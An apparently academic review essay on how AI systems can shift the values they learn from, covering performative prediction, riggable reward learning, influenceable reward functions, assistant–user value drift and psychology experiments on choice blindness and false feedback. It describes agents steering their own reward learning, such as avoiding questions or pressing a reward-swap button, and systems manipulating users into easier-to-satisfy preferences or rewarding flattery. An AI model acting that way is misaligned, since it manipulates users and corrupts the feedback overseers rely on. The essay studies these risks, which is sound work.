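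Suppose one group of users would choose the warm reply 70% of the time if left alone, and a mirror-image group 30% of the time. Suppose also that predictions are slightly self-fulfilling, so that each percentage point by which the forecast departs from 50% moves users' choices a fifth of a point in the same direction. For the first group, a forecast of 0.5 + θ leads to an actual rate of 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining stops at θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, where the system forecasts 75% and users choose the warm reply 75% of the time. The average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.33, where the system forecasts 83% but users choose the warm reply only 77% of the time. The error there is 0.183, against 0.188 where retraining stops. A developer who minimises prediction error therefore does so partly by making people more predictable, because the exaggerated forecast pushes their choices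 further from 50%, where choices are hardest to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. The other two numbers describe the loss function. γ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. For squared error they are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means people must change less than the model does. Retraining can fail to settle when people respond too abruptly. For example, if every outcome is 0 when the estimate is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, retraining flips the estimate between 0 and 1 for ever.

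When the sensitivity is small, the stable and optimal points also lie close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that the points can otherwise be far apart, and identify conditions under which a developer can search for the optimum directly. Such a search is useful to a bank that wants fewer bad forecasts, but less clearly desirable when the system predicts people's values, given how the coin example reaches its optimum.

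Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, extends the idea to alignment, using the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. For example, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to accept AI systems acting on their own. The term is narrower than "reflexive effect" because it leaves out what happens to people while they answer questions for the developer. Großmann uses the concept to argue that alignment has no fixed target, but does not try to measure the shift.

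#### How a small misreading can grow

A simple example with invented numbers shows how such a shift could escape notice. Put people's idea of kindness on a scale from 0 (all frankness) to 1 (all warmth). Let m be the value they would hold if nothing disturbed them, t the system's current estimate, and e their susceptibility, meaning how much of the way from m to t they move once they live with the system. Their values are then

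v = (1 − e)m + e·t

Suppose the instrument reads everyone too high by b, perhaps because the question favours sympathetic answers. Each retraining sets the estimate to the latest reading, v + b. The process stops when the reading equals the estimate already in use, which happens at

t = m + b/(1 − e)

If m = 0.4, b = 0.1 and e = 0.8, the first reading, before anyone has used the system, is 0.5. Exposure to that estimate moves people's values to 0.48, which the instrument reads as 0.58. The next round moves them to 0.544, which it reads as 0.644. Each step is a fifth smaller than the one before, so the estimate approaches 0.9 and people's values approach 0.8. In the limit, the estimate is 0.5 above the undisturbed value, and the values themselves have moved by 0.4. The model nevertheless predicts its measurements perfectly, because the predicted and measured readings are both 0.9.

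An auditor who could measure people's values perfectly would do only slightly better. She would find people at 0.8 and the estimate at 0.9, so she would report an error of 0.1 and miss that people's values had moved by 0.4.

Most of the shift comes from the high susceptibility. With e = 0.5, the same misreading would move people's values by 0.1, and with e = 0.2, by only 0.025. With e = 1, the estimate would climb by 0.1 every round without stopping, a case the convergence condition rules out. If the instrument is accurate (b = 0), people's values end up where they started, at m, for any susceptibility below 1.

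They would also return to m as soon as the developer withdrew the system, because D(θ) depends only on the current model. A change that disappears with the system looks more like a change in how people express a value than a change in the value itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a later variant in which each round's data also depend on the previous round's, so that people adapt gradually and their history affects their later responses. That variant fits values better. The survey also notes that the basic theory lets people react to a model's exact settings, whereas most people see only its outputs.

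### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Retraining of this kind changes people by accident. A different risk arises when an AI agent learns its goal from people while already earning rewards for achieving it, because the agent can score better by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation. It defines a reward function as a rule that scores a complete history of actions and observations, and a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function, given that history.

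In the main example, a child choosing a career asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking offers an easy reward of 10, and medicine offers a reward of 1. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say.

If a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and both parents are sure to give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, even if the child didn't know it. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. They call the process unriggable if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, because the child then has an even chance of each career whichever parent they ask. That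 process is still influenceable, because if the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career.

The formal definitions follow the same lines. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn,

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h], summed over histories h,

is the same for every policy π, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. It is uninfluenceable if

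P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over possible environments μ.

In words, the environment alone fixes how likely each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that can only discover facts cannot change what it expects, on average, to discover. The converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions and the same best behaviour, provided the set of possible environments can be made large enough. The counterpart can look odd, as in the family with independent parents, where it assigns one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents would say "banker". The equivalence concerns averages, so it does not guarantee that the original agent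 follows its parents' wishes in any particular case.

In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the rewards, so that it gains by losing. The chance of ending up with either reward is one half whether or not it presses, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the best policy is to press the button. An evaluator who checked only that the average was fair would miss this incentive.

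Riggable processes can also lead an agent to waste reward. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still does better by asking her, since 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available through the father. Yet asking her is worse under either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce a guaranteed loss of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions.

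They also trained simulated agents in a small grid where a robot walks to a parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. In one setting, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", and it learned to avoid them both. Its reward was an even mixture of the two careers until it asked, so it went straight for the money. This scored 4.9 by the mixed reward but −0.1 by the reward its mother's answer would have given it. A chatbot in the same position would do best by never asking the user a question whose answer might make its job harder.

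Standard RLHF offers some protection here, because the language model cannot influence comparisons that raters made before its training began. The protection weakens when developers collect new comparisons from users of the previous version. Even then, the problem in the grid arises only if training also rewards the model for its effect on later comparisons.

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the agent's goal to a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot affect that reward. If the reward will be written in an hour's time, the agent can write its own. If the agent is told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written had it never been switched on, it again gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For a chatbot, the equivalent is what the user would have valued if she had never used it. This is m in the earlier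 example, and nobody can observe it directly.

The remedy also requires that there be a fact to find about what the user values. If she forms her view of kindness while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues think some raters do, nothing about her beforehand determines her answer. A developer could define her preference as whatever she would say to one standard question, but the wording of that question would then partly determine the preference. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so protecting the goal from the agent tends to limit the user's ability to correct it.

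### Reward functions that change with the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework in which the person changes their mind, unlike the parents in the career example. Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and one fixed reward function scores the result. A Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state, c, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

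In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. In that state, he would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to like them, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped liking them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

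#### Rewarding present satisfaction

One option is to score each step by the values Bob holds at that moment. If inaction scores zero, showing him conspiracies three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Showing them twice breaks even, but over any longer period the best policy is to convert him immediately and keep showing him conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly pursue this objective, because they are rewarded for clicks, and each click reflects the user's state at the time.

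They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way to return to the first. If the system can get a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, then changing them is the best policy over a long enough period. Planning only a short way ahead might avoid this, but it favours clickbait, which gains a click now and loses the user's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

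#### Rewarding the values recorded at the start

Another option is to record Bob's reward function at the beginning and use it throughout. If the developer records it while he is in his natural state, the system leaves him alone, which seems right. If the developer records it after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he drifted back to his natural state, the system would convert him again and disregard his objections. This is reward lock-in, in which a system keeps someone's values as they were when first recorded.

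Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because if the system has kept Bob in the same state, he will give the same answers. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer records his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

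A person may not keep their original values even if an AI assistant serves only those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though each step would score −10 under his new values.

#### Eight objectives and their faults

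Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so favours influence even more |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, or influence away from the original values |
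| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot help them improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
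| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer deems correct | Someone must choose the version, and influence away from it is still possible |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

They compare the usual form of RLHF for chatbots to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that wins them over by flattery or false authority therefore gets a higher rating. They also list RLHF under myopic reward, because the training covers only a short stretch of interaction.

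ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, comes nearest to a solution. A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system at all:

EU_c(policy) ≥ EU_c(inaction), for every cognitive state c

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This would allow a tutor to change a pupil in ways that both the earlier and the later pupil would welcome. But any version can veto a policy, including versions that nobody would want to become, and in Bob's case only inaction passes.

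Each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or can be so cautious that the system does very little. Carroll and colleagues show this with counterexamples, but they do not prove that every other objective would fail too. They also chose the rewards and assumed complete knowledge of how people's reward functions change. They argue that assuming this knowledge strengthens the conclusion, since the difficulty remains even when the designer has it. That is right about what a system ought to optimise, but it is little help in estimating how much harm to expect. A single exposure converts Bob, but if real people changed their minds only slightly after thousands of exposures, the same objective would be just as wrong in principle and would do much less damage.

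The framework has two limits as a model of values. First, Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about them at the time, so it also includes moods and biases. For example, the technique could infer a new reward function for someone who no longer wants breakfast because they have just eaten it. They doubt that such cases should count as changes, but leave the framework neutral on the question. Second, they note that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics doesn't determine which changes are legitimate.

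### A person and a model that adjust to each other

Bob's preferences flip from one state to another, whereas most people's presumably move by degrees. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model gradual change in a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each user has values V, and each assistant keeps an estimate of them, M. At every step,

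new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration

The learning rate λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. α measures how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its stored picture of her. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength" and admit that they are using the term unusually. E represents the values that would serve her best in society as it is now, and w is how quickly she learns them from experience.

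#### Where the two meet

The basic mechanism is easiest to see with every other force set to zero, so that the user and assistant respond only to each other. Suppose, again for illustration, that the user starts at V = 1, the assistant's estimate starts at M = 0.6, and α and λ are both 0.1. After one step, the user has moved to 0.96 and the estimate to 0.64. After two, they are at 0.928 and 0.672, and they continue to converge toward 0.8.

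The quantity λV + αM stays constant throughout, because the user's movement subtracts exactly what the assistant's adds. The meeting point is therefore

(λV + αM)/(λ + α)

with V and M at their starting values. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, so that λ = 0.01, they meet at (0.01 + 0.06)/0.11, or about 0.636. The user has then covered 91% of the distance between them, compared with half before. In both cases the gap closes entirely, and a test comparing the assistant's estimate with the user's values would find perfect alignment. Only the starting values show who moved.

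#### The lock-in result

Tomašev and colleagues then restore the user's learning and let society change at a steady speed. The user ends up trailing behind the values that would serve her best by

(α + λ)/(λw) × the speed of change

The model's default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The user would be 20 steps behind with no assistant, 40 with the default assistant, and 220 with λ = 0.01. The paper describes this as value lock-in, although the values keep moving and only lag behind.

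The distance between the user and the assistant's estimate, by contrast, depends only on λ and the speed of change, not on α. A stronger pull leaves the user further behind society, but the assistant seems no less accurate to her. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so she keeps using it, in what they call a trust trap.

They prove that, under these conditions, total error always rises with α, so the best constant alignment strength is as close to zero as possible. Much of this conclusion follows from defining E as correct, since any pull towards something else must then do harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can change for the worse, for example by weakening human rights protections, and that attachment to older values might then protect people.

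They also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with values in 60 dimensions, and subjected them to sudden changes in what society required. Recovery was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a smaller run of 150 steps, with a large shock at step 30, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 appeared trapped. But Tomašev and colleagues prove that any such displacement eventually dies away. Solving their equations with the default λ and w shows that, when the run ended, users with α = 0.5 would still have had over a third of the distance to cover, and those with α = 0.1 about 6%, so the apparent trap is a long delay. We can't tell how serious that delay would be in practice, because a step does not correspond to any period of real time.

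The delay would be worse if society's requirements followed what people currently value. Tomašev and colleagues calculate that if institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from society, change proceeds at half its outside pace without assistants, and at a third of its outside pace with assistants for which α equals λ.

An extension in the appendix is more relevant to written principles. In it, the developer also pulls every assistant's estimate towards a fixed set of values, C, with strength k. Each user then feels a lasting pull towards C of strength αk/(λ + k). With α, λ and k all at 0.1, this strength is 0.05, equal to the default rate at which users learn from experience, so users in a stable society would settle halfway between E and C. The pull lasts because C, unlike an outdated estimate, never catches up with the user's values. Since everyone is pulled towards the same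 C, differences between groups also shrink.

#### The case for adaptive models

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt. The simplest change is to raise λ, so that the estimate follows the user more closely. They also propose an assistant that weakens its pull whenever the user is far from the values society requires. In their simulation, weakening the pull alone left the estimate at the old values, and the user was drawn back to them once the pull strengthened again. Updating the estimate faster at the same time fixed this.

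The proposal relies on knowing how far the user is from E, which no assistant would know. Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers would need a substitute signal, and finding a reliable one may be as hard as the original problem. Raising λ avoids this difficulty, since it requires only newer information about the user.

However, faster updating corrects only the error that comes from a stale estimate. Suppose the assistant also overestimates the user's values by b, as in the earlier example. In an unchanging society, the user then settles at E + αb/w. With the default settings and b = 0.1, she ends up 0.2 away from where she would otherwise be. The formula does not contain λ, so faster updating only gets her there sooner. A developer who sees the estimate tracking the user closely could not tell from that alone whether the assistant was following her values or changing them.

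### Which numbers anyone has measured

None of these papers uses human data to estimate how much people's values change in response to a system's picture of them. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but specified the applicants' responses to the model rather than observing them. Armstrong and colleagues chose the career rewards and the parents' probable answers, and Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's −100 and +100. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording how the population changed after each one, and they note that such a study could be very expensive or even unethical.

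In the DeepMind model, λ is a design choice that a developer could look up. The pull α and the learning rate w describe people, and Tomašev and colleagues set both by assumption. They cite experiments in which AI systems shifted people's opinions, which supports an α above zero in some circumstances, but they do not use them to set its size. They also assume that α is the same for everyone, though some users are surely more susceptible than others.

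Researchers know a little more about misreading. The display experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are evidence that b is not always zero, but they used a delivery game and do not provide an estimate of b for questions about kindness.

Susceptibility, e, could be estimated with a fairly simple experiment. Researchers could randomly assign similar people to systems whose estimates differ by 0.2, and measure everyone's values later. If the groups then differed by 0.05, e would be about 0.25 for that length of exposure. A constant misreading would affect both groups equally and cancel out. If e were high, it would need to be measured precisely, because the final error is b/(1 − e). With b = 0.1, a susceptibility of 0.8 leads to an error of 0.5, and 0.9 leads to an error of 1, the full width of the scale.

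## Psychology experiments on asking, choosing and being labelled

Psychologists have run similar experiments without AI for decades. They ask the same question in two ways, have people choose between two things, or show people a false record of their own opinions, and then measure their preferences again. They usually assign people to treatments at random, but many of the experiments concern gambles, posters or faces, and many end within an hour.

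### When the form of the question decides the answer

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. When asked to choose between the bets, students often took the safer one. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often named a higher price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

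The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when asked for an answer in dollars, and on the odds when asked to choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals would disappear once people played for real money, but the reversals persisted in their 1979 experiments. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often have no existing preference to report and form one from whatever the question makes prominent.

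Kanwal and Tran conclude from this literature that asking people for a preference affects how that preference forms. The betting experiments support the narrower claim that the question helps to produce the answer. They don't show that answering changes later preferences, since a student who had priced the long shot highly might have gone straight back to choosing the safe bet. The narrower result is still a problem for developers, because a rater could pick the blunt reply in a comparison but give the warm one a higher score out of ten, and collecting more of her answers would not reveal which reply she really prefers.

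### Whether choosing changes what people like

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two as a gift, and rate them all again. The chosen appliance's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has just turned down a good toaster can feel better by deciding it wasn't so good. Dozens of studies repeated the design, and nearly all found that the gap between the two ratings widened.

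More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose a woman's settled liking is 6.5 for toaster A and 7.5 for toaster B, but her ratings vary and she first gives both a 7. She will probably choose B, because she likes it more. The best guess for her second ratings is 6.5 and 7.5. The gap has grown from zero to a full point, though her liking is the same and the researcher has only learned from her choice which way the first ratings were wrong.

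Adding a control group that made no choice did not solve the problem. About a quarter of people choose the item they had ranked lower, and researchers commonly dropped them before comparing the rest with the whole control group. The remaining choosers' first rankings were therefore more reliable than the control group's.

Chen and Risen tested the point on 80 students, who each ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among those who chose first and by 1.75 places among those who chose last, even though the latter did not yet know that they would be asked to choose. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would definitely receive the print they picked.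 The figures were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the argument's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be repaired for a particular case. The older studies are still flawed, because the students who chose last showed the spurious effect directly. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also produced the effect in a computer simulation of people whose preferences never changed. The simulated ratings spread further apart after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern that psychologists had long counted as evidence for dissonance. Reports that children, capuchin monkeys and people with amnesia change their preferences after choosing have the same weakness.

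Other researchers looked for designs that avoided that problem. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read, and had them pick one anyway. The screen actually showed nonsense strings, so the choices could not reflect people's tastes. People still rated a destination more highly once they believed they had picked it, but not when a computer had picked it. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of conventional studies.

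Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, have since pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign of publication bias. So choosing probably changes what people say they like, by about two-thirds as much as the older literature suggested.

How long the change lasts is less certain. Sharot and colleagues reported traces of it three years later, but Izuma and Murayama doubt the comparison because the same participants made one set of choices on the first day and the control set three years later, and may not have chosen with equal care both times. Izuma and Murayama add that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference between the two conditions at the first session but none at the second.

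The largest single test, Alós-Ferrer and Granic's *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), found no effect of choosing on later preferences when the options were precise and the money was real. Participants first chose between a lottery and a variant that was plainly better or plainly worse, which let the experimenters decide at random, without deceiving anyone, whether the lottery would be chosen or rejected. Participants then chose between that lottery and a new one, with a real trade-off between the two. Those who had earlier chosen the target lotteries took them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The analysis covered 586 people, and the researchers had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.2.

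This result makes it unlikely that the act of choosing alone changes preferences. It does not count against the idea that hard choices change them, because the first choices in this experiment were so easy that nobody had anything to justify. Alós-Ferrer and Granic suspect that the earlier effects depended on options people could not judge precisely, such as faces, or holidays described only by a place name. Kanwal and Tran likewise report that choosing changes preferences mostly where they were already weak or uncertain.

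Raters are often unsure in this way about which of two pieces of advice is kinder. A rater who hesitates and then picks the warm reply may end up liking that reply a little more. But the poster experiments measured people's liking for the same posters again, and a rater rarely sees the same reply twice. Her idea of kindness would change only if the liking spread from that one reply to warm replies in general.

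### Asking people what they will do

Asking people to predict their behaviour can also change it. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half said they would. When a caller later made the request, 31% of them agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, and they have looked for it in voting, exercise, blood donation and shopping.

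The average effect across studies is much smaller than the one Sherman found. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *The Question-Behavior Effect*, covered only randomised trials on health and found an average of 0.09, along with evidence that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.09 means that roughly four more in a hundred do it. A third review, by Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), found an average of 0.14, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies.

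Even where the effect is real, it needn't involve a change in values. The people Sherman telephoned presumably thought well of charity already. Predicting their own behaviour reminded them of this and made refusal slightly embarrassing. Elicitation still affects behaviour outside the questionnaire in such cases, but it does so by bringing conduct closer to a value that people already hold. Answering questions about kindness might make a rater kinder for a week without changing what she thinks kindness is.

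### Telling people what they chose

In the experiments closest to the loop between a user and a system's picture of her, researchers give people false information about their own preferences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six pairs, participants then picked up what should have been the chosen photograph and explained their choice. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

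Participants detected only a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed odd. In the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, a failure known as choice blindness. When they saw all the pairs again later in the session, they picked the same face as before in 93% of the untouched pairs but only 57% of the swapped ones. For swaps they had missed, the figure was 44%, so they now preferred the face they had turned down more often than not. They also rated the rejected faces more highly at the end, when each face appeared on its own.

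People might have come to like the rejected face more because they had looked at it for longer. A second experiment, with 20 people in each of two conditions, tested this by openly handing some participants the face they had rejected and letting them look at it for ten seconds. These participants stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% among people who had been tricked. That difference only just reaches significance, and the analysis treats each person's several choices as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first experiment has the same flaw, but its effect is large enough that the flaw matters much less.

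Participants picked the same face 93% of the time when nobody interfered, which is evidence that they had real preferences and that their answers were not non-attitudes. Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing one has made a choice affects later preferences more than the act of choosing does. They also suggest how the same change could happen without any trickery. Someone who slightly prefers one option may pick the other by chance, take that pick as evidence of her own taste, and come to prefer it. Raters often reverse their slight preferences within days, so they must make many such slips.

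#### Political opinions a week later

The experiment on faces tested a matter of taste and ended the same day. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested political attitudes and followed participants for about a week. Participants in Sweden used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with twelve proposals, such as offering free homework help to every elementary school pupil. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, but the tablet had moved two of the four, chosen at random, to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The first experiment had 140 participants and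 the second, a replication, had 232.

| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shift in altered answers, on a 100 mm scale | 12.8 mm | 4.6 mm | 12.1 mm | 7.3 mm |
| On the opposite side from the original answer: alteration accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| On the opposite side: alteration corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
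| On the opposite side: answer never altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The second row is the most striking, but it overstates the trick's effect. The tablet altered randomly chosen answers, but participants chose which alterations to accept, and they accepted more where they had been less confident. Those opinions might have drifted more anyway. Counting both accepted and corrected alterations, about 26% of altered answers in the first experiment were on the opposite side a week later, compared with 12% of untouched ones. In the second experiment, the figures were about 27% and 17%. The effect is therefore real and lasts at least a week, but it switches the side of perhaps one altered answer in eight.

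Strandberg and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to explain their answers, including the altered ones, while the rest only confirmed them. They report that accepted alterations shifted opinions by about 10 mm more when people had argued for them. This would matter for rating work in which raters have to write down their reasons. But explaining also led people to correct more alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so the accepted alterations in the two groups are not directly comparable. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 mm to the shift, which could have been chance in both experiments. People who talked for longer about an altered answer they had accepted did not shift further.

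These figures allow a rough estimate of susceptibility, the fraction of the distance people move from their original answers towards a system's picture of them. In the first experiment, the original answers lay on average 23 mm from the middle of the scale, and the tablet showed them about 25 mm from the middle on the other side, so the false answers were about 48 mm from the original ones. Minutes later, people had moved 12.8 mm towards the false answers, which gives a susceptibility of 0.27. After a week it was 0.10. The second experiment gives 0.24 and 0.14.

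At 0.14, a system that kept retraining on its own users would enlarge a constant misreading by only about a sixth, far less than in the runaway cases in the mathematical models. But participants saw the false picture only once. Someone who saw the same picture of herself every day might move further towards it, or have more chances to notice that it is wrong.

### Predictions and labels

Few systems swap people's answers, but many display a guess about what someone will like. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website, to re-rate films they had rated before. Some users saw a prediction that was deliberately too high or too low, and their new ratings moved towards it. Users were also less satisfied with the system when its predictions were distorted, so they noticed a problem even while the predictions were influencing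 them.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, found the same effect with television programmes and jokes that participants had just seen, and more distorted ratings shifted participants' own ratings further. Part of this may be anchoring, in which seeing any number moves a person's next answer towards it. That would change how people use the scale but not how much they enjoy what they are rating. In later experiments, the same researchers found that made-up ratings also changed how much people would pay for a song, even straight after hearing a sample. People who are spending money have a reason to consult their own taste, so this result is harder to dismiss as a change in how they use a rating scale. It still doesn't show whether they would enjoy the song more a month later.

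Labels can affect how people describe themselves as well as what they think of a product. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) showed people advertisements and told some of them that the advertiser had chosen the advertisement based on their browsing. People who believed that an advertisement for a "green" product had been chosen this way described themselves as more environmentally conscious than people who saw the same advertisement without that explanation. They were also more interested in buying the product and more willing to support an environmental charity. The effect appeared only when the label was plausible given their actual behaviour.

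This resembles the case of a user who reads on a settings page that she "prefers gentle feedback". She would probably find that label plausible, since it is based on what she has done. Because only plausible labels have this effect, people are protected from absurd ones, but a fairly accurate profile has more power to shape someone than a bad one. The gift to charity is also some of the better evidence of transfer in this literature, since a donation is a different act from the purchase that the advertisement invited. But Summers and colleagues measured these effects soon after people saw the advertisement, and a label that affects someone's self-image for only an afternoon has not changed her values.

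### From posters to moral values

Moral values are probably harder to change than a taste in posters. People have usually argued about them, acted on them and chosen friends who share them, so a single false record is less likely to change them. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which party loyalty stayed the same over almost four decades. In their own first experiment, the answers that the tablet did not alter moved by only about 1 mm, on average, between the tablet and the first paper survey. Even a change in taste can fade. In an experiment they mention, false feedback changed people's preferences for faces at first but had no effect a week later.

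However, caring about a subject doesn't seem to be enough to make people correct altered answers. In the second political experiment, people who described themselves as politically engaged were no better at correcting them. People did correct more if they held a view confidently, took an extreme position or scored well on a short test of careful reasoning. In earlier work, the same group altered people's answers to survey questions about moral issues, and participants missed more than half of the alterations. The researchers told participants about the trick soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether those moral judgements would have stayed changed.

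The political studies are most realistic when they take place near an election. Johansson and colleagues report that the method strongly influenced voting intentions a week before a national election. The studies in Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, all took place close to real elections, and he says in Lund University's *New PhD* (2020) that two of the experiments led US citizens to express less polarised views of the presidential candidates. People hear such opinions challenged every day during a campaign, so the effect is less likely to be confined to matters they haven't thought about.

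An opinion on a policy is different from a value. Someone who turns against free homework help may care about poor children as much as before and have changed her mind about what helps them. The survey a week later repeated the same proposals, so some participants may simply have remembered the altered answer and wanted to be consistent. Strandberg and colleagues did not test whether participants later argued differently with their friends or changed their views on related questions where the tablet had not altered their answers.

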